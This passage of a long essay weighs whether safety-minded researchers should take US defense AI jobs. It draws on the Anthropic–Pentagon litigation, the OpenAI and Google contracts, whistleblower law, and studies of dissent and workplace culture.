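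Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no basis for thinking Anthropic would. She blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the department may choose its own AI suppliers.

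On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good intentions were no defense, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic could not switch off a model it had already delivered, but the majority reasoned that the department would eventually need newer versions, which Anthropic trains. The majority also found that Hegseth had punished the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product.

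The different definitions explain part of the conflict. But the courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted, and differences between the laws can't explain that. For now, the Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former national security officials supported the request a week later. They argued that because Congress gave that court sole authority over such designations, its ruling will determine how the department can treat every defense contractor. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court will probably take this case too, because it has reversed rulings for the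 executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have decided by early December.

### The Pentagon's case for "all lawful uses"

Hegseth's statement of February 27 demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". The president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, he wrote, "not unelected tech executives". The department's argument runs roughly as follows:

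1. Elected leaders, acting within the law, should decide what the armed forces do.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use puts its own judgment in place of theirs.
3. A supplier's limits could also make a system fail during an operation.
4. So suppliers should accept every lawful use.

The department offered some evidence for the third premise. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department he had no objection to that use. The appeals court's majority still called the prospect of constrained models shutting down during operations "deeply sobering", according to Reuters'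 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The first premise is hard to reject. Few people would want a chief executive to decide which wars to fight, and someone who trusts Amodei's judgment might not trust the next executive's. The second premise is weaker. A company that won't sell a product for one purpose isn't giving anyone orders. The department can buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

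That reply works less well for collective refusal. Refusal would have the most power if every company able to build a frontier model refused the same use. But the democratic objection would also be strongest then, because the companies would in effect have settled a question that Congress had left open.

The people refusing can answer that a use can be lawful without voters having approved it. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies may buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyze it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance of Americans. Congress never voted for that use of AI, which became practical because the technology changed faster than the law. Officials also interpret the law themselves, often in secret. These are good reasons for Congress to legislate and for companies to hesitate until it does. They show that the law may have gaps, but not that a company's limits are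 better than the law's.

### What OpenAI negotiated

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. At least one senior employee resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak defended the agreement in a personal essay, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He would have preferred his company to avoid weapons and spying, and he called the possible designation of Anthropic terrible, but he thought the deal offered real protection. He said it ruled out domestic mass surveillance, including through purchased data, and the use of OpenAI's models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. He also said OpenAI would not work with the department's intelligence agencies for the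 time being, and would keep its own safeguards in the system and its engineers on site.

Barak put more weight on the safeguards than on the contract's wording. Someone who wants instructions for a bioweapon may need to get past a model's defenses only once, but mass surveillance requires a very large number of queries, so safeguards that catch only some of them might be enough to expose it. He did not claim success, and he accepted that OpenAI's models might eventually help people select targets, which he called a "very heavy burden".

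One reader of the essay objected that a contractor usually cannot end a government contract just because the government broke it, so OpenAI might have no remedy. Another doubted that safeguards would recognize surveillance, because each query could look like ordinary data analysis and the company might keep no record of the queries. That reader thought even 50 percent was an optimistic estimate of OpenAI's chance of preventing legal mass surveillance if the department acted in bad faith. Barak replied that a court case was unlikely but would at least expose the surveillance, and he agreed that the safeguards would need new methods.

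Barak's case therefore depends a good deal on the department's good faith. If officials mostly intend to respect the limits, written terms and on-site engineers can prevent misunderstandings and catch mistakes. If they don't, the engineers may be the only people outside the government who could notice violations, and they will be working under secrecy rules.

### Google's contract and the DeepMind resignations

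Google agreed in April 2026 to let the department use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. In the contract, the models are described as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the department. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

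Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. He wrote a framework of limits and oversight for government AI contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. He also lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay published in July after he had left, Turner writes that nobody at the company evaluated his framework and that senior managers insisted Google would not give in.

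In June, a Google director also resigned over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October, the BBC interviewed several DeepMind employees who had resigned or were about to. Biddle reports that one of them, Sofia Liguori, wrote in her resignation letter that she no longer believed the company's technology would be good for society on balance.

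Another was Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher whose reasons were closer to those of people who fear losing control of AI. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's interviews, reports that he said Google's oversight was too weak to deploy AI safely in military and classified settings or to develop superintelligence safely. Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process and protects employees who raise concerns.

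With these departures, Google may have lost some of the people most likely to object to its next contract. Turner could hardly have done more from inside, so he probably gave up little influence over this deal by leaving. It is harder to say what he might have achieved on a later one.

### Bargaining power in 2018 and 2026

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's contract | Analysis of drone video, $9 million at first | Gemini on classified networks |
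| Employee letter | About 4,000 signatures | About 600, later about 1,000 |
| Companies accepting similar terms | Few had frontier AI to offer | Most leading American developers |
| Cost to a company that refuses | Lost business | Lost business and possible blacklisting |
| Result | Google did not renew | Google kept the contract |

Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, so the Maven signers were nearly 5 percent of the workforce. The workforce has since more than doubled, so 1,000 signers are well under 1 percent. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some employees didn't know about the 2026 letter or even the deal, because managers had barely mentioned it. Layoffs had also weakened the staff, and the researcher thought automation was making a revolt like the one in 2018 harder to organize.

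Giving in to employees can also cost a company more now. In 2018 Google gave up work that it hoped would bring in $250 million a year. Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars. Suppose replacing one engineer costs a company $2 million. A credible threat that 125 engineers would leave could then match a loss of $250 million, but it would take 1,000 to match a loss of $2 billion. If the Washington ruling stands, every supplier has to consider that larger loss. Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing and risking the designation.

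Workers do have one advantage they lacked in 2018. Far fewer people can train a frontier model than can build an image detector, so losing a few dozen key researchers might hurt a company more than a petition with thousands of signatures. The researchers would need to coordinate across companies, since one who leaves Google for OpenAI still works for a Pentagon supplier. Some employees have tried to coordinate. A commenter on Barak's essay counted almost 1,000 Google employees and almost 100 at OpenAI who had signed a joint petition called Not Divided. Employees of both companies also filed a brief in Anthropic's case, though supporting a competitor in court is a much weaker step than threatening to resign. Both employers signed with the Pentagon anyway.

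### Whether government employees can refuse together

Employees lose much of this power inside the government. Google's employees could ask their company to drop one customer and keep the rest of its business, but the Defense Department's testers have no other customer to serve. The law also forbids federal employees to strike. In 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who did, although they were hard to replace and the country badly needed them. Civilian officials can resign, but service members usually can't leave before their term ends.

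Potential applicants have more freedom. The government's pay scales and clearance rules would make it hard to replace a whole group of specialists who stopped applying. But the effect depends on which posts stay empty. Leaders who want targeting software can pay a contractor to write it, while leaders who see testing as an obstacle may test less. A general boycott by safety-motivated people could therefore do the most damage to testing, the work they care about most.

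A more selective refusal might suit insiders better. Testers could agree on a minimum standard of evidence and all decline to approve any system that falls short of it, as professional engineers may refuse to sign an unsafe design. A manager could not then get a quick approval by asking a more obliging tester. Leaders could still remove the requirement for a tester's approval, but doing so would leave a record.

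If the researcher with two offers declines the defense job in private, the refusal doesn't contribute to collective action, because nobody else learns of it. Refusing would have more effect if the researcher explained why in public, and more still if other candidates had also agreed to refuse unless the department gave testers the power to block a release.

### Evidence that refusal slowed, improved or moved the work

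No one can show that the Maven protest slowed military AI unless the department releases the planned and actual delivery dates for its detectors before and after Google left, preferably alongside those of a similar program that lost no supplier. Long vacancies and higher bids from contractors would also be evidence of delay. A larger budget would not settle the question, since a program can grow and still be late.

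If refusal only moved the work, another supplier would have delivered much the same capability at about the same time and on similar terms. Claude's removal fits this fairly well. The department gave itself 180 days to replace it, and Maven's users had other models by September. But Hegseth had said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", so the replacements may have been worse at some tasks. Comparing the old and new models' error rates on the same military work would show whether the armed forces lost anything, and whether the change made civilians safer or less safe.

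Improvement is the hardest to establish, because it requires finding a use that a negotiated limit prevented. OpenAI's terms on surveillance are the best candidate. The publicity around Anthropic's refusal probably helped OpenAI's staff and customers press for those terms, though Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that unpublished parts of the contract could undermine them. Google signed on weaker terms two months later, so the gain did not spread even to the next large supplier.

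## Secrecy, dissent and resignation

A tester working alone inside the Defense Department can object or leave, but can't organize a boycott. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organization "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". Voice can include arguing, complaining or refusing to sign.

Managers are more likely to act on an objection if they believe the person raising it might quit. Suppose a tester wants two more months of trials, and the program would lose six months finding a replacement. A manager who cares only about the schedule should agree to the trials if the tester is more than one-third likely to quit otherwise. The manager will judge that likelihood by whether the tester has other offers and whether they have made the same threat before and stayed. But if the program can go ahead without a tester's approval, a manager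 who sees testing as an obstacle may welcome the resignation.

Resignations can also weaken dissent among those who stay, as the DeepMind resignations may have done at Google. Hirschman's example was a public school that loses its most demanding parents to private schools and then gets fewer complaints. Some later scholars concluded that people have power only if they can leave easily. Schoppa replies in *Taking Voice Seriously* that people who can't easily leave have more reason to organize and demand change. That may be true of parents, but it doesn't help service members much, because they can't resign at will or form a union.

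### Staying quiet to stay useful

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson 1968) tries to explain how able officials led the country into the Vietnam War. It describes an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials don't object to one decision so that they can keep their influence for a later one, which may never come. Their influence depends mostly on a reputation for being effective, which they lose if they object too often. They also avoid resigning because they expect to have even less influence outside government. Thomson saw even rich and famous men stay quiet for these reasons.

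Officials who did object could be given a hearing without changing policy. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began expressing doubts about the Vietnam War, his colleagues made him their devil's advocate. They invited him to speak at intervals, but the war kept growing. This let Ball feel that he had fought for the right side and let his colleagues feel that they had fully heard the case for restraint. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Hirschman, who drew on Thomson's article, added that colleagues can easily discount a dissenter whose views they can predict.

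To calm the war's critics, the White House also used doubters, who understood those critics better than anyone. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations about Vietnam. A well-known safety researcher could end up calming a defense office's critics in the same way.

Thomson's article is one participant's account, and he had his own silence to explain. It doesn't show how often officials who wait for a better moment get one, or whether those who speak up early do any better. Thomson also conceded that the war might have grown faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner.

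The trap might work like this in AI testing. A tester is responsible for the imagined Army drone that attacks vehicles after losing its radio link. The plan calls for 299 field trials under jamming without a failure, enough to rule out a 1 percent failure rate with 95 percent confidence. In March the test range is overbooked, and the program manager asks to move about half the trials to a simulator that the tester does not trust. In June engineers retrain the model, and the manager asks to repeat only 60 of the field trials. In September the jamming equipment is available for only 30 of those. The tester agrees each time to avoid becoming known as the person who always says no, and the drone passes every trial.

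| After this decision | Relevant field trials | Failure rate the results can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 299 | 1% |
| First waiver: simulator | 150 | 2% |
| Second waiver: retrained model | 60 | 5% |
| Third waiver: less jamming | 30 | 10% |

In December a commander wants to use the drone against an enemy that jams radio links, so the drone would often choose targets on its own. The tester objects that it might attack the wrong thing one time in ten. The manager correctly replies that the tester accepted this evidence in September. To object now, the tester has to disown three earlier approvals. Thomson noticed the same thing in Vietnam policy, where each decision gave officials a larger stake in the ones before it.

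Keeping quiet is sometimes right, though. Suppose an objection today has a 20 percent chance of success, and keeping quiet would raise the chance from 20 to 30 percent on a decision next year that matters three times as much. If today's decision is worth 1, keeping quiet gives up 0.2 and gains 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. But the tester gets that gain only by still being in the post next year and objecting then. If the chance of both is below two-thirds, as it may be in an office that has just lost half its staff, it is better to speak now.

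### What the law allows

Thomson published his article less than two years after he left. For the rest of their lives, former intelligence staff must submit writing about their work for government review before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without this review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, although the government had not argued that it revealed any secrets. Giving a classified test report to a journalist can lead to prison, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defense.

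Secrecy also makes resignations less informative. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos, and outsiders might not even notice if someone resigned from the Super Intelligence Office, whose website now names only two people.

Federal employees who strike can lose their jobs and spend up to a year and a day in prison. Testers should get legal advice before agreeing among themselves to withhold approval, because an organized slowdown may be treated like a strike. Most civil servants may refuse an order that would require them to break a law or regulation, but that right does not cover an order they merely think is dangerous.

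An overruled insider can lawfully take a complaint to Congress or to an inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. In the intelligence agencies, an employee with an "urgent concern" normally reports it first to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. The legal definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A tester who discovers faked results clearly has an urgent concern, but one who thinks a 5 percent failure rate is too high probably does not. Safety-motivated people are likely to have many disagreements like the one over the failure rate.

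| | Leaving | Striking | Where to report retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant | At any time | A crime | The Office of Special Counsel, or an inspector general in the intelligence agencies |
| Contractor's employee | At any time | Usually legal | An inspector general, then usually a court, except in intelligence work |
| Service member | Usually at the end of a term | A crime | An inspector general |

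Contractors' employees can quit or strike, but their employer can usually dismiss them without giving a reason. Service members must obey lawful orders, but nobody may stop them from lawfully writing to a member of Congress. Contractors' employees, service members and civil servants can all lose a security clearance, as Oppenheimer did. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals, may not decide whether an agency was right to deny or revoke a clearance.

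These protections have weakened for some people. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A rule from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), in effect since March 9, 2026, created a category of federal jobs that influence policy, called Schedule Policy/Career. People in these jobs cannot appeal a dismissal. They also can't take a complaint of retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, and their own agencies will enforce the ban on retaliation instead, according to OPM's *Prohibited Personnel Practices for Schedule Policy/Career Employees* (2026). Trump has since signed an order removing job protections from certain employees, according to Law360's *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections*. Staff who draft AI directives seem more exposed than testers who run trials.

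OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said "the whistleblower protections are there", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career*, by the watchdog group POGO, calls them "merely symbolic" without independent enforcement. POGO has the better argument, since an agency accused of retaliating will now judge the complaint.

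Insiders may also not know their rights. In August 2026, the NSA's inspector general examined five of the agency's nondisclosure agreements. Four did not mention whistleblower protections, and the other lacked the currently required wording (Government Executive, 2026). The administration is considering a large government-wide expansion of such agreements. Virginia Democrats have responded with a bill that would let whistleblowers go to court (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*).

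*Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes a recent case at a civilian agency, where a worker's data showed that an AI tool was hurting veterans' claims. The agency approved his blog and then let him go. In September it failed to block his case.

Courts have sided with other dismissed officials. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reports that a divided appeals court upheld an order in favor of intelligence officers fired over diversity assignments. In October a federal judge in New York rejected the argument that civil service law usurps the president's power, according to Wagner (2026). So the law still protects some people, but slowly, and a tester who wins reinstatement two years later will have had no say over the drone in the meantime.

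### How a workplace changes people

An insider may also stop wanting to object. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied how this can happen at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. He says in a talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, that he had no clearance and could enter only the cafeteria. So, starting in 1987, he spent about two years sharing houses with lab employees, going to church with them and playing on their sports teams. One scientist gave him the names of five colleagues, who referred him to others.

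Gusterson expected the nuclear weapons designers to be conservatives but found more liberals, some of whom had protested against the Vietnam War. They rarely said they had set out to design nuclear weapons. They had liked the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the equipment. Most were sure that nobody would ever use the bombs. In an interview with the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, Gusterson recalled that one designer told him working on conventional weapons would be immoral.

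When Gusterson asked scientists about ethics, many said that they thought about it but their colleagues didn't. He concluded that the lab gave them no place to discuss it together. A scientist could therefore feel alone in having doubts that many colleagues shared.

Gusterson's book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) describes how the Livermore weapons lab encouraged a common outlook among its scientists. Security checks made them feel part of a select group and led them to police themselves, for instance by staying away from peace activists' meetings, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). One wife learned about her husband's project only by sitting in on his interview. Nuclear tests served as an initiation, and solving the hard technical problems they posed strengthened the scientists' belief that competent people could control the weapons. According to a passage reproduced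 by the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the labs, Livermore "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements". A military AI team might similarly grow more confident with every system it deploys, even if it never sees most of the failures.

Gusterson did not measure what people believed before they joined, so he can't separate the lab's effect from the kind of person who takes such a job and stays. He found people through a chain of introductions and may have missed loners and those who had left, though he did meet one man who had been terrified by an aboveground explosion and eventually quit weapons work. Not everyone conformed. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, told Congress that the country could keep its weapons reliable without testing them, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. The labs won that argument in the late 1980s, but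 testing stopped in 1992, after the Cold War ended. Gusterson's study is good evidence that a secret workplace can sustain a shared view and keep doubts private, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to an AI researcher who arrives already worried.

Outsiders' groups shape their beliefs too. A researcher at a civilian safety group may hear mostly from people who fear AI, and may depend on them for friends and future jobs. Gusterson had been an antinuclear activist. His views began to soften when he debated a Livermore scientist at a high school, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*.

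Insiders may also learn facts that ought to change their minds. A tester who finds that analysts reject most of a model's suggestions has good reason to worry less about that model. But insiders can still get relevant facts wrong. One warhead designer flatly denied that the United States had a treaty commitment to end the arms race, so Gusterson mailed him the treaty.

When someone in one of these jobs becomes less worried, it may help to ask what changed their mind. Having watched analysts reject nine suggestions out of ten is a reason that someone else with access can check. The person should be more suspicious of the change if the worry simply faded over two years of friendly contact with colleagues.

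### Limits to set before starting

Some evidence supports written limits. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 94 tests in 2006 and found that people were considerably more likely to reach a goal if they had planned what to do when a particular situation arose. Most of those goals were far easier than quitting a job, and nobody seems to have tested the method on military staff. A useful limit for the drone tester would be never to sign a waiver unless it states the combined effect of all the earlier ones, which would have put the 10 percent figure on the September form.

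Setting a review date is mostly common sense, but there is evidence for also setting a minimum result to reach by then. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students who had chosen an investment that then failed gave it more new money than students who had not made the original choice. Itamar Simonson and Staw later found that setting a minimum target in advance made people less likely to keep investing in a failing product. An insider could decide to leave after 18 months unless their work has changed at least one rule or fielding decision.

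The evidence for having an outside confidant is indirect. In the 1950s Solomon Asch found that people went along with an obviously wrong majority much less often if one other person gave the right answer. But that person was in the room, and an outside friend can't hear anything classified. The friend can still keep a copy of the insider's limits, provided they contain nothing secret, and ask whether the insider has started to reinterpret them. To discuss doubts about classified work, the insider needs a colleague whose clearance and duties cover that work.

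Having six months of expenses saved would make a threat to leave more believable and easier to carry out. It also helps to keep doing some publishable work. Livermore scientists who wanted to leave could not always show prospective employers what they had done, and Gusterson thought they had "mortgaged their careers" to national defense.

It also makes sense to learn the lawful reporting channel in advance. The protection it offers may be weak, but a complaint sent to the wrong person may not be protected at all. An applicant can ask the employer which inspector general covers the post and whether the post is in the Policy/Career category.

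## How the arguments apply to particular jobs

Reporting channels and job protection differ from post to post, but published career advice seldom goes into that much detail. It mostly compares departments, and advisers disagree about the Defense Department.

### What career advisers say

80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, first published in November 2025, names Defense and Commerce as examples of especially promising federal departments. The group's 2026 guide, *AI policy in the US government*, still lists Defense as relevant but cites "significant potential for harm" and says the group has not recommended many roles there. Both views could be right, since a department can matter a great deal and still offer few jobs that reduce risk. But the guide doesn't explain what the harm is or which roles are exceptions, so it is little help to someone with a particular offer.

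The guide gives no such warning about the intelligence agencies. It says they work on cybersecurity, the global balance of AI power and monitoring dangerous uses of technology, but does not mention bulk surveillance or the intelligence used for air strikes. The NSA belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, so the warning covers it only as part of the Defense Department. The lack of a warning about intelligence jobs does not show that they are safer.

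80,000 Hours also warns that people in any government post can do harm by accident. They might tie AI safety to one political camp, or give the false impression that the risks are under control. Bad policies are much harder to reverse than bad think tank reports are to correct. However, 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) reports that federal employees said they did good more often by stopping harmful policies than by starting useful ones, though it acknowledges that the group could not check their stories.

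### Military experience and job boards

*Military Service as an Option to Build Career Capital*, written by a US Army lawyer for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can), argues for joining the armed forces. The lawyer found that service brought enormous credibility on defense questions and taught how rules work in practice. Strict rules on storing ammunition, for example, can lead a unit to fire every round at the range to avoid the paperwork. Someone who has seen this might predict that a busy unit would also try to avoid filling in a 40-page form for reporting AI failures.

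The lawyer acknowledges that soldiers can die, that the work is "morally fraught", and that soldiers have "zero bargaining power" over where they live or what job they do. The lawyer advised on many strikes in Afghanistan but did not find this especially complicated morally, because the rules were strict and the role was to minimize harm. Years in uniform also made hierarchy and nationalism more attractive to the lawyer, who says these values added to earlier ones without replacing them. A critic could see this as the kind of change Gusterson studied at Livermore.

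80,000 Hours advises against joining the military as a route into AI policy, because recruits start with years of unrelated work. It does value military experience that people already have, as does High Impact Defense, which John Fogle started to help people with military backgrounds find careers that do more good. A British officer who now works in AI security has taken it over and is considering whether it should also put researchers in touch with military experts. Civilian researchers could then gain some of the lawyer's practical knowledge without enlisting, although the experts could not discuss anything classified. The initiative mostly helps people leave the armed forces, so it offers little support for joining them.

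One participant in an online discussion thought the defense industry was probably not the best path for most people, but made an exception for those who already had relevant connections or experience, especially in AI safety or biosecurity. The participant expected one ethical employee to change little in a large bureaucracy, and pointed out that better weapons can be destabilizing.

Other critics object to how advisers advertise jobs. In 2023 some complained that the 80,000 Hours job board presented posts at leading AI companies as handpicked ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. Readers could click straight through to an application without seeing the group's cautions, and a listing might make the employer look safer than it was. The group replied that technical safety work at these companies was not harmful overall and that even some other roles there could be good career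 steps. One critic later said that changes to the board had mostly resolved the complaint. A defense job listing on such a board could mislead readers in the same way unless it included those cautions.

### Leaving AI companies and leaving government

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He urged those who truly put safety first to leave the leading AI companies (Bengio, 2026). He accepted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that their safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to release. He also admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Bengio has a stake in this, since he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit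 that is trying to build safe AI and wants to recruit the people who leave.

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says employees of these companies have rare influence that "may disappear soon". One of its examples is Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Her career also fits Bengio's advice, because she used her experience after leaving OpenAI, though she had to work there first to gain it.

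80,000 Hours' longer treatment of the question, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), judges roles separately. It favors safety research, information security and work on release policies, and advises people to avoid most other posts unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders. It also reports that companies have encouraged applicants for safety roles to try out for other positions, which a defense contractor could easily do too.

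Judging each role separately makes sense for defense jobs, but Bengio's argument for leaving applies less well to them. Researchers at AI companies build the next model, so it might arrive later if enough of them left. A defense tester mostly affects how soon the armed forces use a model that a company has already built. People who leave an AI company can also help build a safer competitor, but people who leave US defense jobs don't have that option because the country has only one military.

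Other differences make defense work harder to accept. Nobody wants the accidents Bengio fears, while targeting software is meant to help attack people. Former company employees can usually explain in public why they left, but former intelligence staff must have the government review what they write. On the other hand, many company employees own shares and would lose money by leaving early, whereas civil servants don't get richer when their department uses more AI.

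### Five tests for six jobs

The ratings below describe a typical American job of each kind. Ratings in italics are judgments, and the others rest mainly on law, documents or the record of similar work. A large difference between the applicant and the likely replacement counts in favor of taking a beneficial job and against taking a harmful one.

| Job | Authority to change outcomes | Difference from likely replacement | Closeness to lethal or surveillance use | Push toward speed or race thinking | Freedom to object or leave |
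|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting engineer | *Low* | *Low* | High | High | Medium |
| Release tester | *Low to high* | *High* | Medium | *Mixed* | Medium |
| Model-security engineer | *Medium* | *Medium* | *Low to medium* | *Low* | Medium |
| Research-funding manager | High | *High* | *Low to medium* | *Medium* | *Medium to high* |
| Analyst of foreign AI programs | *Medium* | *Medium* | *Medium* | *High* | Low |
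| Policy official | Medium | *Medium* | *Medium* | *Mixed* | Low |

Nobody has measured how much safety-motivated people differ from their replacements in any of these posts, so the ratings in that column are judgments. The last column has the best support because it follows mostly from employment and secrecy law. These ratings assume that the engineers work for contractors, that the other four are civilian government employees, and that the policy official is in the new Policy/Career category.

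### Targeting engineers and release testers

The targeting engineer's job is the hardest to justify as a way of reducing risk. Maven's record in Iran shows how directly such software is involved in killing and how much it can speed up strikes, though not how much any one engineer adds. The engineer can set a detector's thresholds but has no say over which war it is used in. MacAskill (2017) concluded in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* that a career that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if its benefits seem to outweigh the harm. Someone who expects the software to be used only in a just defense may disagree, but the contract won't guarantee that it will be.

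This verdict would change most if the programmer had a written assignment to check targets that other people have chosen. Without that assignment, the programmer could instead build test software for a civilian evaluator such as METR. 80,000 Hours also suggests working at companies that use AI for purposes such as medicine without advancing the most powerful models.

The case for taking a job as a release tester depends on whether a failed test stops a release. If it does, the tester can keep a dangerous model off classified networks, which no outside group can do. If superiors ignore the results, the tester may only make people trust the weapons more.

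Testers probably have more influence when the Defense Department is acquiring a model, because nobody has yet trained troops to use it or planned an operation around it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a federal hub for testing models, with particular attention to this stage.

The researcher with two offers should therefore take the defense job only if the office can block releases, or if a particular decision-maker has asked for the results and is likely to act on them. Otherwise the civilian group is better, because it can publish its findings for every developer and government to use. A job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation falls between the two, because its staff don't approve weapons but their findings may influence what the military buys.

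### Model-security engineers

80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful AI systems is beneficial no matter how responsible the company is. This seems less certain for an army, which may also need its targeting systems protected during an unjust war. Whether an engineer should take a security job therefore depends most on which system they would protect.

Security work at an AI company is the usual alternative, and a strong one. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* says that government accounts for only a small fraction of the jobs in this field and pays less. It also reports a shortage of people, especially in infrastructure security, hardware and methods for verifying compliance with AI rules. Because of this shortage, a post in either government or a company may stay empty if a good candidate declines it. A replacement security engineer also doesn't need to care about AI risk to do the job well,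 so the table rates the difference as only medium.

Companies are competing for people with intelligence experience. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring the company's own staff. So security work at a company can involve surveillance too, and it might make employees more nervous about raising concerns.

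Most security engineers who want to prevent the theft of frontier models should probably start at the companies that train them. The NSA is the better choice for someone who would work with secret intelligence about the thieves and pass usable warnings to several companies. NSA experience can also lead to a company job later.

### Research-funding managers

Program managers at DARPA and IARPA are frequently responsible for research projects worth more than $10 million a year, according to 80,000 Hours. Suppose a manager spends $10 million a year on safety research for four years, and a replacement would have spent half as much on equally useful safety research. The manager then directs an additional $20 million to safety. TrojAI shows that such money can help build a research field whose methods remain public.

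The job can still speed up military AI, particularly if the program aims to make people trust autonomous systems enough to use them. But US departments spent about $11 billion on autonomous military applications in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, so one $10 million program is less than a thousandth of that. The program's effect could be much larger than its share of spending if it produces a new training method, but probably not if it produces a test for hidden triggers.

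Whether this job is worth taking depends mostly on who chooses the research problem. A manager who can propose a program on detecting deception has one of the best of the six jobs, but one who inherits a program to make drone swarms harder to stop may spend years working on other people's priorities. An applicant could ask to see a program that a recent manager designed from scratch.

Private grantmaking is a realistic alternative. 80,000 Hours says these jobs are hard to fill and don't require grantmaking experience. Private funders don't need a military reason for a project, but they can't easily arrange access to classified systems. Britain's ARIA, a public research agency that also funds AI security, may suit people who can't work for the US government.

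### Analysts and policy officials

Analysts of foreign AI programs are rated high for race thinking because they directly influence beliefs about rivals. However, there is no good record of how often they calm or alarm their readers. Their work can also help officials choose which foreign laboratories to spy on or sabotage.

The most important factor is whether the analyst sees the final summary and can restore any uncertainty removed from it. If not, a think tank may be better. An analyst there lacks secret sources, but other experts can check the published work and the analyst can correct it in public. Andrew Selee, a former think tank executive quoted by 80,000 Hours, thought most think tanks would "probably fail most of the time" if judged by whether governments adopt their policies. Reports that governments ignore do little good, though they are also unlikely to start a race.

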